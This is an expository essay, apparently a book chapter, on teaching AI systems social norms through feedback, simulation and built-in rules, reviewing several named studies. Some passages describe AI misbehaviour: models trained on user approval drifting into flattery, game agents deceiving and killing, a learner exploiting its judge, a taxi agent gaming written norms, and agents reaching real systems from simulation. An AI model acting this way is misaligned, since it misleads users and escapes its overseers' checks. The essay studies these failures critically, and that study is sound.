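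Jin and colleagues developed two methods of learning from such records, which they call reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). Both use a "persona", a short summary of what a user seems to prefer, which a language model writes from the user's earlier conversations.

In the first method, the model uses the user's follow-up to rewrite an unsatisfactory reply, and training favours the rewrite over the original. The second method also works when the user never replied. The model writes 64 candidate replies, and a reward model, which is trained to predict how people would judge a reply, scores each one given the persona. Training then favours the highest-scoring candidate over the lowest-scoring one.

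Both methods adjust the model to increase

$$\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x,p)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x,p)}\right]\right).$$

Here $y^+$ is the better reply, $y^-$ the worse one, $x$ the conversation and $p$ the persona. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before training, and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start, the two models are identical and $\sigma$ gives 0.5. If training doubles the probability of the better reply and halves that of the worse one, the bracket equals $\log 4$, and with $\beta = 1$, $\sigma$ gives 0.8.

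### How much the users contributed

Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and compared its replies with ChatGPT's original replies in conversations held back from training. OpenAI's o3 model estimated which reply each user would have preferred.

| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's reply (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5 |
| Rewrites without the user's feedback | 46.3 |
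| Rewrites guided by the user's feedback | 52.0 |
| Reward model without a persona | 47.9 |
| Reward model with a persona | 51.3 |

The guided rewrites raised the score by 19.5 points, but rewrites that ignored the feedback raised it by 13.8. So about 70% of the improvement was possible without the feedback. In a smaller test, ten people judged 50 replies each and preferred the models trained with the two RLHI methods to the untrained one 72.6% and 74.0% of the time.

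The users' feedback also needed heavy screening. Jin and colleagues discarded rewrites that the reward model scored below the original reply and filtered the rest for quality. Guided rewrites gained 23.4 points on the user evaluation with these filters, but only 2.5 without them. WildChat contains harmful requests and feedback that contradicts what the user asked for earlier, and a model trained on unfiltered data learns from those too. The filtering serves a similar purpose to Ghasemi and Crowley's trusted signal, but it relies on a reward model that may share the users' biases.

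Another reason for caution is that a user's complaint could end up attached to a reply the user never saw. Jin and colleagues didn't want to train Llama on OpenAI's text, so they removed ChatGPT's replies from the records and had Llama write new ones. If a user had told ChatGPT to be briefer, Llama's reply might already have been brief.

### Learning with hindsight

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) presents a way for a model to learn from a user's follow-up without writing a new reply or using a reward model. In one example, a user wants a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model answers yes but adds a full sentence, and the user complains.

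If the same model could see this complaint in advance, it would be less likely to write the extra words. The method measures this for each token, a word or piece of a word, in the original reply:

$$A_i = \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's probability for the $i$-th token, given the conversation and the reply up to that point, and $q_i$ is its probability for the same token when the user's follow-up is also included. Suppose the first extra word has $p_i = 0.6$ and $q_i = 0.06$. Then $A_i = \log 0.1 \approx -2.3$, and training makes the word less likely. The "yes" has about the same probability in both cases, so training barely changes it. Kleine Buening and colleagues call this self-distillation, because the model learns from a better-informed version of itself.

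A model trained this way can learn which words the user objected to, whereas Cobot attributed a punishment to its last action as a whole. When the follow-up was unrelated, such as an arithmetic question after a request for an email, the values of $A_i$ were close to zero.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a selection from WildChat that is rich in implicit feedback. The gains were mostly small. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares replies to general requests, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on a set of hard mathematics and coding prompts. When trained on 14,000 random WildChat conversations instead, Qwen3-8B still improved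 slightly on the first two tests but got slightly worse on the hard prompts.

Simply copying the recorded replies did much worse, lowering Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score to 18.9%. This isn't surprising, since some of the replies came from older models and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

None of these tests measures flattery, where I expect trouble. If a user responds to honest criticism by writing "I only wanted encouragement", a model given that reply in advance will assign a lower probability to the critical words, and training will suppress them. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their method maximises the hidden reward of the user in the conversation. This helps someone who wants shorter emails, but it also more or less amounts to maximising that individual's approval.

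### Recorded trials and live ones

Training on recorded conversations doesn't subject anyone to new trial and error. The developer can filter out hostile users' conversations first, train the model many times, and discard the bad versions. This is a substantial advantage over a robot that has to offend another customer each time it learns something.

But every recorded reply was first given to a real person. If users were dissatisfied in more than half of WildFeedback's roughly 20,000 conversations, the collection contains over 10,000 disappointing ones. Those users wanted help with their own tasks, and the harm, mostly wasted time, was done before the researchers began their work. The method makes some use of mistakes that a deployed chatbot was going to make anyway.

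Records also show only how people reacted to old behaviour. No WildChat user saw the rewrites that Jin and colleagues trained on, so the judges had to guess how users would have received them. When a company releases the trained model, its users are the first people to experience the new behaviour at scale. In the case of the GPT-4o update, collecting thumbs ratings had done no obvious harm, and the trouble began when people started using the model that OpenAI had trained on those ratings.

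Jin and colleagues nevertheless argue for live learning, in which a deployed model continually learns from its own conversations, and they expect major gains from it. The feedback would be about the current model's behavior and would reflect people's changing needs. Users might also give more feedback if they knew the model would learn from it. This is a serious argument for norms, because a model trained once on old conversations will keep following customs that people have dropped.

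Live learning can also be fast. Kleine Buening and colleagues had one language model play a user who liked short, casual and simple answers, while another updated itself after each message. After 50 exchanges, the updated model's replies beat the original's over 85% of the time. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences, the model soon reversed its behaviour.

A real user could presumably teach a model to flatter them, or to be cruel, just as quickly. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't by itself distinguish benign from hostile teaching. They suggest including principles in the prompt used to interpret the feedback, and they say using people's conversations this way calls for transparency, consent and governance.

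### A loop with pauses

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a deployed model in rounds instead of after every message. Users' systems record what happens while the model is in use. On the developer's server, a model reads these records and writes general lessons from them. The developer then trains the deployed model to act as if those lessons were in its prompt, and returns the improved version to users, whose systems record its use for the next round.

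The loop was tested on two text games whose rules the models had to discover. In one, the model must cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole, and in the other it must push a box onto a target. Success rates rose over the rounds. In the lake game, the smallest model's replies also shrank to about 70% of their original length by the third round.

The games are a much easier case than people. Falling into a hole in the ice counts as a failure for every player, and the game's feedback is always accurate, whereas people sometimes give false feedback to be polite. In Ghasemi and Crowley's terms, the game's feedback has no bias, so the experiment can't show whether the loop would drift towards flattery.

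Because the lessons are in words, a person could read them before training starts and easily spot and delete a line such as "users are happier when I agree with them". The same lesson is invisible in a million thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Being able to check the lessons could help with norms, although Dong and colleagues didn't test the design for this purpose.

The length of a round matters too. OpenAI says it made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, with tests before each release. Even with these tests, it took two days after the full release of the April update to recognise the problem. A chatbot that retrained every night would by then have learned from two days of conversations with the flattering version. OpenAI was unusually frank about its errors, but it didn't say how large it expected the gains to be, how many people were in the A/B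 test, or whether they knew about it.

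## What simulated worlds cost and what carries over from them

When a company retrains a chatbot on its users' reactions, those users are the first to meet its new mistakes. In a simulated world, the same mistakes would affect no real person. Malle and colleagues accepted that a machine could practise there, but suspected that creating the world might be as hard as building in the norms. Whether they were right depends on which part of the world we mean, because a designer has to supply three quite different things:

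- situations in which the norm matters, such as a crowded ice-cream stand;
- people who behave plausibly, for example by leaving gaps in the line and letting friends join them;
- reactions that track the real norm, so that the learner loses reward when it breaks the norm and only then.

Simulated situations have become fairly easy to produce. *STARLING* (2024) presents 100 text games for training agents, written with help from language models. *MoralityGym* (2026) makes 98 scenarios from the trolley problem by varying who is on the track, whether the agent has to pull a lever or push someone, and whether it has to sacrifice itself. *ABHBench* (2026), which is for testing models rather than training them, takes its dilemmas from six chapters of the commercial game *Detroit: Become Human*. But the situations that are easy to produce are often not the ones an agent needs to practice. A robot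 that will carry trays through a hospital ward, for example, can't practice that on trolley problems.

### Realistic reactions can teach the wrong norm

Suppose a designer builds a perfectly realistic simulation of an ice-cream stand, where customers object to a queue-jumper as rarely as the bystanders in Cologne objected to littering. With so few objections, the robot learns to cut in, as in the earlier example.

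To teach it to queue, the designer has to make the simulated customers stricter than real ones, for instance by having them object every time. The program then needs a test for when to object:

$$\omega = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the robot orders before someone who was already waiting} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This line is the norm, and the designer had to know it before the robot started training. It also needs the exceptions. If the simulated customers reprimand a robot that someone has waved forward, the robot will learn to refuse such offers. Li and colleagues likewise had to write down each hidden rule in NormGym before a newcomer could discover it.

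On the content of a norm, Malle and colleagues if anything gave simulation too much credit, because the designer needs both the norm and a world to put it in.

However, people can often recognise a violation without being able to define it, so labelling a thousand scenes may be easier than writing a rule that covers them. Alcaraz (2026) points out in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* that designers often have to write rules by hand, and that the reasons for exceptions can be even harder to find. An agent that knows a norm may also need practice to follow it while doing a job. "Stay half a metre away from pedestrians" is a one-line rule, but the navigation robot that Hirose and colleagues pretrained on recordings still needed practice to keep to it and reach its goal.

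### Six months of labels for 25 games

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) uses ready-made situations and characters from 25 text adventures by Infocom, a leading games company of the 1980s. In these games, the player types commands and reads what happens. Together they contain 1,838 locations and nearly 5,000 objects.

The games lacked suitable reactions. Their scoring often ignores wrongdoing and sometimes rewards it, as when the player kills a lizard in a gruesome way. The researchers labeled 17.2% of the actions that earn points in expert walkthroughs as immoral.

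A team of graduate and undergraduate students spent six months adding those labels. They learned the games' programming language, read more than 400,000 lines of code, and marked the lines where a player could do something morally significant. Each label records whether the action is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3, where attempted theft is a 1, theft is a 2 and murder is a 3.

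This is decent evidence for the 2019 claim, because all six months went into the part that overlaps with building in norms. And the students' task was comparatively easy. They labelled an action immoral if it had a bad side, even if the circumstances might justify it, so they didn't have to decide when it was justified. Most people also agree about murder and theft, whereas someone labelling actions in a care home would have to find out who may sit in which armchair.

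### Penalties and bans in Jiminy Cricket

Hendrycks and colleagues then trained agents on the games by Q-learning. They gave some of them an "artificial conscience", a language model trained on short descriptions of right and wrong behaviour. It gave each command $a$ a score $f(a)$ for how immoral it was. If the score was above a threshold $\tau$, the command lost 10 points of estimated value:

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - 10 \cdot \mathbb{1}[f(a) > \tau]$$

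The last factor is 1 when the score is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. Ten points were enough to ban the command in practice. As an alternative, the researchers let the agent act and subtracted 0.5 from its reward afterwards. They also tried both methods with the students' labels in place of the conscience.

The table shows the harm to others per episode, which is the total seriousness of everything harmful the agent did. Without any correction, it was 3.13.

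| Source of the judgement | Penalty after the action | Ban before the action |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 2.15 | 1.90 |
| Students' labels | 1.26 | 0.13 |

The language model's bans reduced harm by 39%. (Hendrycks and colleagues also give 64%, which seems to come from dividing the difference by the lower number.) The agents completed almost as much of the game, 3.64% instead of 3.68%.

The bottom row matters most for trial and error. Both agents used the students' labels, but the one that learned from penalties did about ten times as much harm as the one with the ban. A penalty larger than 0.5 might have reduced the difference, although heavy penalties made NormGym's learners give up on their goals. One advantage of penalties is that they come after the action, so they can depend on its consequences.

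The conscience couldn't do that, and its only input was the command, turned into a sentence such as "I take the lamp", which is the same whether the lamp belongs to the player or to a neighbour. This is a serious limitation for norms that depend on context.

These scores are now mostly of historical interest, since none of the trained agents got through even 4% of the games. Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *TextQuests*, later gave the same games to general-purpose language models. Without hints, GPT-5 passed 37.8% of the checkpoints in an average game. We can't compare the harm scores with those from 2021, because the runs were longer and the measure of progress was new. Among the 2025 models, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 got about equally far, at 30.9% and 31.2%, but their harm scores were 18.7 and 30.4. Finishing the games requires some wrongdoing, but evidently not as much as Grok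 4 committed.

Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the way researchers use the games has also changed. Phan and colleagues didn't train the models on the games. They used the labelled game world only to test what the models had learned about right and wrong elsewhere.

### What practice adds in MACHIAVELLI

In 2023, Pan and colleagues introduced MACHIAVELLI, a much larger collection of 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes. The player chooses from a list of actions. The labels cover 13 kinds of ethical violation, including deception and killing, as well as harm to other characters' well-being and attempts to gain power.

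Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, tested several kinds of agent on ten of these games. They scored the agents with labels that combined the judgements of several experts. One agent learned only to collect points. A second one, following a design by Pan and colleagues, had an artificial conscience while it learned. Mujtaba and colleagues' own method leaves the first agent as it is and corrects its choices afterwards, by mixing two sets of probabilities:

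$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{points}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{labels}}(a)$$

$P_{\text{points}}$ favours actions that earn points, $P_{\text{labels}}$ favours actions that a classifier considers harmless, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them.

| Agent | Points (% of maximum) | Violations (random play = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 |
| Trained for points with a conscience | 27.7 | 106 |
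| Corrected afterwards, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 15.6 | 100 |
| Corrected afterwards, $\alpha = 1$ | 11.9 | 95 |

Training for points alone made the agent behave much worse than one that chose at random. Training in a simulated world with the wrong reactions is therefore worse than no training.

Mujtaba and colleagues emphasise that their method needs no retraining and commits the fewest violations. But the agent trained with a conscience seems the better compromise. It committed only slightly more violations than the corrected agents and kept 93% of the points, while correction at $\alpha = 0.5$ lost nearly half of them. This may be because an agent with a conscience during training has thousands of attempts to find harmless routes to its goal, whereas an agent corrected afterwards has learned only harmful routes and gets stuck when they are blocked. The comparison is imperfect because each corrected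 agent avoided one kind of violation at a time and the two methods used different classifiers.

So practice can add something that a rule alone doesn't, but it doesn't help decide what the rule should be. Mujtaba and colleagues also ran their method in reverse, and it made a well-behaved agent deceive and kill more. The designer's labels determine the direction of the learning, which works equally well either way.

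The situations can also distort what an agent learns. Agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because the games often offer a milder wrong as the alternative to a grave one. A robot trained on these games might treat lying as the normal way to avoid violence, because the writers seldom included an option that involved neither.

Mujtaba and colleagues trained their classifiers on one set of games and tested them on others, and some of the learning carried over. The classifiers recognised labelled violations in the new games with an average accuracy of 88.8%. This is encouraging, but both sets of games were fiction labelled under the same definitions, and a hospital ward would be a much bigger change.

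### People played by language models

A language model is an obvious candidate for the second part of a simulated world, the people, because it can answer anything, while the characters in a text adventure can say only what their authors wrote. *Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses language models for both the people and their reactions.

They work in an environment called Sotopia, where two models play characters with private goals. In an invented example, one character wants to borrow a car and the other wants to keep it at home without causing offence. The training goes as follows:

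1. GPT-4o plays both characters. It writes each remark on the basis of the speaker's goal and the conversation so far.
2. When the conversation is over, GPT-4o gives a score $G$ for how well a character reached its goal. It then rates how much each remark contributed, as a number $A_t$ between 0 and 1. The remark earns $r_t = G \cdot A_t$, so a remark with a contribution of 0.5 in a conversation with a score of 8 earns 4.
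3. GPT-4o rates the remarks in the same way for how much they helped the relationship and how much the speaker found out. The final reward is the average of the three ratings, after rescaling.
4. A reward model learns to predict this number from the conversation up to that point.
5. The learner, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B, first copies GPT-4o's conversations. Then it writes remarks of its own, and training makes those with a high predicted reward more likely.

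No human reacts to anything in these five steps. In the last step, the reward comes from the reward model's prediction, not from the simulated partner's response.

Sotopia also has ratings for keeping secrets and following social rules, but Yu and colleagues left both out of the final reward. They note that a misleading claim can get a negotiator a better deal, in which case this reward may well credit the claim. Their world therefore has situations and people, but its reactions track success and rapport, not norms. A designer could add the rating for social rules, but the learner would then be following GPT-4o's idea of those rules.

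### Half of the gain reached human raters

Yu and colleagues had both GPT-4o and people score how well the trained models achieved their goals. The first row in the table shows an earlier method, Sotopia-π, in which a model copies good conversations, including its own.

| Training | Score from GPT-4o | Score from people |
|---|---|---|
| Sotopia-π | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Reward for the goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
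| Reward for goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 5.89 |

From the first row to the last, the score rises by 0.97 in GPT-4o's ratings and by 0.48 in people's ratings, about half as much.

Rewarding the goal alone added 0.37 points by GPT-4o's scores and 0.39 by people's. Including the other two ratings added a further 0.60 points by GPT-4o's scores but only 0.09 by people's. Yu and colleagues recommend the combined reward, but most of its advantage over the goal-only reward appears only in the scores from GPT-4o, which also supplied the rewards.

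They conclude that the learner isn't exploiting its judge, because the gains held up with five different judging models and five different partners, and because people's scores rose too. These results are reasonable evidence that the learner acquired some real skill, but weaker evidence against exploitation, since language models trained on similar text may share the same weaknesses. Several models agreed closely about which remarks deserved credit, with correlations above 0.7, but a shared bias would also produce that agreement.

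The people in this test also only read the conversations. A remark that seems skilful to a reader may feel pushy to the person hearing it, so even the human scores don't measure how the model would do with a human partner. They probably give an upper limit on what we can conclude from the experiment.

### How a learner finds the weak spots

The simulation gap is the difference between how a policy $\pi$ performs in the simulated world and how it performs among people:

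$$\text{gap}(\pi) = \bar{R}_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - \bar{R}_{\text{real}}(\pi)$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the average reward. The gap can grow because a learner looks for whatever earns the most, including actions that the simulation rewards too highly. If the simulation's errors were random and the learner ignored them, the gap might stay small.

Language models that companies have trained to be agreeable may play people who are too forgiving. In the queue example, suppose that simulated customers object to 90% of silent cuts but to only 5% of cuts that come with an apology (these numbers are invented). Cutting in is worth 1 to the robot, waiting is worth 0.6, and a reprimand subtracts 2. A silent cut is then worth $1 - 2 \times 0.9 = -0.8$ and a polite one $1 - 2 \times 0.05 = 0.9$, so the robot learns to apologise and push in. But when Milgram's assistants said "Excuse me" in the New York queues,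 somebody reacted about half the time, which makes a polite cut worth $1 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0$. The simulation overvalued the polite cut by 0.9, and the robot would have done better to wait.

The simulated customers were nearly right about silent cuts, and a test that sampled the robot's actions at random might have found little wrong with them. The problem came from the one action they misjudged, because training steered the robot towards it. More training in the same simulated world would strengthen the habit.

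Simulated people may also be too similar. If one model plays all the customers, they may be equally patient and respond to the same phrases, even when the designer gives them different names and ages. A real queue can include someone who shouts, someone who says nothing and never comes back, and someone who doesn't speak the robot's language.

Even in a game with excellent characters, the learner can start again, unlike in life. Phan and colleagues found that their models played notably better when they could return to any earlier point in a game. This is a sensible way to explore puzzles. But if a robot has learned to test whether a question is offensive by asking it, that habit works only where the robot can take the question back.

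Gazi and colleagues describe a learner that trained entirely in the racing simulator Gran Turismo and then beat champion human players with no further learning. It could crash as often as it needed to, and the essentials of the task stayed the same from one race to the next. The races against people also took place in Gran Turismo, so only the opponents changed, from simulated to human. That change would matter more in learning norms, where most of the difficulty comes from the people.

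### When asking the model would do as well

If a language model plays the customers, their objections reflect what the model has learned about queueing. A designer who wants to know whether cutting in is rude could ask the model directly. Simulating a thousand customers who all object adds nothing to that answer, because all the objections come from the same model.

The conscience in Jiminy Cricket used roughly this direct method, judging each command without simulating anyone's reaction. So did the training in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026), where models play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and part of their reward is a score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the quality of their moral reasoning. Nobody had checked those scores against human moral judgements. This lack of checking is the main weakness of the direct method. Simulated people played by an unchecked model have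 the same weakness, but it is harder to notice because a character who says "Excuse me, there's a line" sounds like evidence about people.

Acting out a scene can still add something when the effects of an action take several steps to appear. Yu and colleagues compared rewards that GPT-4o gave when it saw only the conversation so far with rewards that it gave after reading the whole conversation. The first kind didn't help at all, with a score of 6.69 against 6.76 for a model that had only copied conversations. The second kind raised the score to 7.81. The same judge gave much more useful rewards once it could see how things had turned out. (It was also the judge in the final test, so some of this gain may not carry over to people either.)

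Practice can also make a learner better than the model that teaches it. On the 14 hardest scenarios, with GPT-4o as the partner, Yu and colleagues' small model scored 7.17 and GPT-4o scored 6.97. A model, like a person, may be able to describe what tact requires and still be poor at it.

A designer could therefore begin by asking the model about the norm and checking a sample of its answers with people from the community. If the answers are wrong, simulated people played by that model will teach the wrong norm. If they are right and the action is simple, such as leaving a certain door shut, the designer can build the norm in and skip the simulation. Simulation is worthwhile when the answers are right but the behaviour is difficult.

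### Norms to practise and norms to learn on site

Simulation suits norms that a designer can state and a program can check, but that are hard to keep while doing something else. Examples are keeping a distance in a moving crowd and maintaining confidentiality in a nursing home. To practice confidentiality, a robot could face ten thousand simulated visitors who plead, flatter, or claim to be doctors to learn a resident's diagnosis. The designer knows what counts as a violation, a program can detect it by searching the robot's replies for the diagnosis, and every failure during practice would have been grave in real life. Making the simulated visitors more persistent than real ones even helps.

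A simulated world protects people only if the AI agents in it cannot reach real systems, and in 2026 agents did reach them during training or testing.

Other norms need evidence from the place itself. The robot can't learn from simulated visitors whether a particular resident wants her daughter to know, or whether the staff close a door for privacy or to keep out the draught. Nor can it learn how strongly people there insist on a norm, which exceptions they allow, or whether they have recently changed their minds. A designer who asked the residents and staff could give their answers to the robot directly, without putting them into a simulation first.

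A single conversation in the nursing home involves both kinds of norm. With practice, the robot can get good at declining to answer without being rude, but someone who knows the family has to tell it when to decline.

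## Built-in norms first, learning second

The nursing-home robot needs someone to tell it what to keep confidential, and in their 2019 paper Malle and colleagues recommend a "hybrid" design for this. Researchers first identify the legal, moral and social norms for a particular role in a particular community, such as a care assistant in one nursing home, and designers build those norms into the robot. The robot then revises them as it works, using instruction, other people's behaviour and its consequences, and approval and disapproval. When it is unsure, it asks for advice.

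The robot starts with both prescriptions, which give it goals, and prohibitions, which stop it from pursuing certain goals. Each norm has a context, a strength and an estimate of how many people follow it, which the robot updates by watching people and asking them questions. Checking every possible action against every norm could take too much computing, so the robot might first compare a planned goal with the short list of things it ought to do in that place. If the goal isn't on the list, the robot can ask whether to go ahead.

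Built-in norms could prevent a lot of mistakes. In the invented example from earlier, a robot needed 4,800 violations to learn 400 prohibitions, or 12 for each. If its starting norms cover 90% of the prohibitions and it always obeys them, 40 are left to learn, which takes

$$40 \times 12 = 480$$

violations. The designer can also make sure that the 4 grave prohibitions are among the 360 built-in ones, so that the remaining mistakes are minor. But those 40 may be harder to learn than average, because the norms that researchers miss are probably the local and unusual ones.

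To obey its starting norms, the robot still has to recognise when each one applies and practise following it. Reinforcement learning can help with the practice.

### Written norms as a source of reward

In *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019) automatically turned written norms into rewards. Their simulated robot, Robby, has to get a pack of batteries from a shop. The norms require a buyer to take the goods, to pay at the place for paying, and to take the goods before paying. A separate table links these general terms to the shop, where the buyer is Robby, the goods are the batteries, and the place for paying is the cash register.

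A program follows Robby's actions and marks each norm as fulfilled, violated or neither. Robby receives a reward of 1 for fulfilling all of them, but a robot that starts with random moves rarely does so. In a harder version, which also required Robby to pay before leaving through the door, Tomic and colleagues added a smaller reward for the first time Robby fulfilled each norm. With five norms, each of these rewards was 0.2. They stopped after any violation, so Robby could not break one norm and go on collecting rewards for the others.

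Ending the episode at the first violation worked slightly better still. Robby lost 0.0001 points per step, so a restart might have let it avoid further losses, but the researchers deducted the points for the remaining steps anyway.

The written norms also indicated what the robot should pay attention to. In a shop with 13 items, an ordinary learner received 162 numbers describing its surroundings and succeeded in one of ten training runs. A learner that received only the 39 numbers describing objects named in the norms succeeded in almost all of its runs. When the researchers redefined "goods" to mean a drill instead of the batteries, this learner bought the drill without retraining.

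The trained policy was also tested in a simulated factory, where "goods" meant a box on a conveyor belt and "paying" meant leaving the box at a container. It succeeded in most episodes, while a learner that started from scratch in the factory made no progress in 4 million steps. This kind of transfer could greatly reduce the number of mistakes a robot makes in each new place. However, the factory robot was reusing a pattern of behaviour (fetch an object, then take it somewhere), and the experiment didn't test whether people in a factory have the same norms as people in a shop.

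Robby also followed the norms of only one setting at a time. Real shoppers have to pay, avoid bumping into people, and keep their noise down. A robot that knocked over customers on its way to the register would still have earned the full reward.

### A taxi that finds a loophole

The pipeline Alcaraz presented in March 2026 is named after Pinocchio. The puppet stands for a learner that pursues reward, and the cricket who advises him stands for a program that judges whether the learner has violated a norm.

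Designers supply the norms, either by writing them or by extracting them from data with an existing method. Another algorithm searches records of behaviour for exceptions to a known norm. These records can mislead, because a street full of illegally parked cars looks like an exception to the parking rule.

The judging program represents the views of several stakeholders. In one example, a self-driving taxi stops on the road, which a norm forbids. The taxi company's model includes the argument that taxis may stop briefly for passengers. The police's model includes the counterargument that there is a parking space nearby. An argument stands if nothing attacks it, or if arguments that stand defeat all its attackers. Here the police's counterargument defeats the company's exception, so the norm applies and the taxi receives a violation signal of −1.

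If two arguments conflict, the program uses a ranking of the stakeholders to choose between them. If the ranking doesn't resolve the conflict, the program treats the norm as not applying. A nursing home might well prefer that privacy norms apply in such cases.

The taxi learns two separate values for each action: the task reward $Q_R$ it can expect and the violations $Q_V$ it can expect, counted as negative numbers. It first keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest reward. Suppose it wants to pick up a passenger in a city with a speed limit of 50 km/h:

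| Action | Expected reward $Q_R$ | Expected violations $Q_V$ |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | −1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | −1 |

The taxi drives on at 50 km/h to the parking space. If the designer had subtracted a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward for each violation, as in the queue example, the taxi would have stopped on the road whenever $100 - \lambda > 60$, or $\lambda < 40$. With the two values kept separate, the designer doesn't have to guess how large a penalty is enough, and no reward can outweigh a violation.

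Alcaraz tested this on a 10-by-10 grid with norms against driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. After 2 million training steps, the taxi committed no violations and earned 77 of the 79 points possible without them. When the program randomly cancelled the exception to the speed limit in some training episodes, the taxi learned to respect the cancellation too. A version that tolerated one expected violation took a shortcut across the pavement and earned more points.

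In another test, the taxi no longer lost points for time spent without a passenger. The norms allowed it to speed in the evening if it had a passenger and was running late, so it waited until evening before picking anyone up. It then drove fast and earned the highest possible score without violating a norm. Alcaraz calls this "norm avoidance" and proposes ways to limit it elsewhere in the thesis. It is also a good argument for the second half of the hybrid, learning from approval and disapproval, because a passenger who had been waiting since the morning would have complained even though the taxi broke no written norm.

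### Explaining and settling conflicts

Suppose a care robot hears a resident fall behind a closed door. One norm requires it to wait for an answer before entering, and another requires it to help quickly. A robot trained only on rewards might value entering at 3.1 and waiting at 2.4. It would go in, but it couldn't tell a nurse which norm it had broken or why. With explicit norms, the robot can identify the conflict and say that it put helping ahead of privacy. If the nurse disagrees, she can correct that ranking directly instead of punishing the robot until its learned values change.

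Malle and colleagues propose settling such conflicts by treating violations of stronger norms as worse. The simplest version of the Pinocchio pipeline counts all violations equally, which can go badly wrong. If a robot can avoid revealing a diagnosis only by interrupting a visitor and leaving a question unanswered, it will reveal the diagnosis, because that counts as one violation instead of two.

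Alcaraz describes two ways to fix this, weighting the norms or ranking them strictly. If the disclosure has a weight of 10 and each rude act a weight of 1, keeping the secret through two rude acts has a penalty of 2, while revealing it has a penalty of 10. Weights still allow many small violations to outweigh a grave one, so the robot would reveal the secret if keeping it took eleven rude acts. Under a strict ranking, it would keep the secret however many people it offended. Which method is better depends on the norm, and the people in the nursing home are better placed to decide than a programmer.

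### Blocking a violation or penalising it

Both Robby and the taxi learned from violations they had already committed, which did no harm in a simulation. Among people, a designer could use the same written norms to block the actions instead. Suppose a robot has 20 possible actions and 8 of them are forbidden. If it picks at random, it breaks a norm 40% of the time. With 7 of the 8 blocked, it breaks one only about 8% of the time, and most of its exploration goes to acceptable ways of doing its job. In the Jiminy Cricket games, agents with a ban based on the students' labels did about a tenth as much harm as agents that received penalties.

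Alcaraz objects that a filter which checks only the next action can lead to a worse violation later. For example, a robot with a trolley can either cross a lounge while residents are watching a film, a violation with a weight of 1, or continue along a corridor. The corridor is permitted, but 20 steps later the robot will unavoidably block a stretcher, a violation with a weight of 5. The filter forbids the lounge, so the robot takes the corridor. A learner that estimates all future violations chooses the lounge, provided it doesn't discount them much. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the blocked stretcher counts for only $5 \times 0.9^{20} \approx 0.6$, so the learner also chooses the corridor. Alcaraz therefore recommends not discounting violations in tasks that end.

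A robot that has only trained behind a filter also struggles when every available action breaks a norm, because it has never learned which violation causes the least trouble. Designers could therefore let the robot learn from penalties in simulation, where obstructing a stretcher hurts nobody, and then use a filter to block the gravest violations once it works among people.

### Principles from a crossing game

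A program can reward or block actions based on a norm only if someone has written that norm down, and people often can't describe how they coordinate with each other. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to extract such norms from behaviour. They had 96 people play a game in pairs. One player controlled a pedestrian's speed and the other a vehicle's as both approached the same crossing point. Each player started with 50 points, lost some by changing speed, and gained 50 for crossing first. A collision left the vehicle's player with −100 points and the pedestrian's with −150.

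The researchers compared the more and less successful of 3,456 rounds and derived three principles:

- *Outcome predictability*: in good rounds, it soon becomes clear who will go first.
- *Value alignment*: one player pushes ahead and the other gives way.
- *Advantage awareness*: the player with the better starting position or speed, or with less to lose in a collision, tends to go first.

They measured predictability by the entropy of the three possible outcomes (pedestrian first, vehicle first, or collision):

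$$h = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

If all three are equally likely, $h$ is about 1.58. If one has a probability of 90% and the others 5% each, $h$ is about 0.57. For value alignment, each player received an angle from 0° (purely selfish) to 90° (purely altruistic). In good rounds, the two players' angles soon added up to about 90°.

Yang and colleagues then compared reinforcement learners trained only on the task reward with others whose reward also included terms for the three principles. For example, a term could subtract a little reward for every moment the outcome remains unclear. The principles improved coordination in this form too, while agents trained on the task reward alone performed poorly. One likely reason is that most of the game's points depend on the final outcome, so a learner gets little guidance on how to make its intentions clear along the way.

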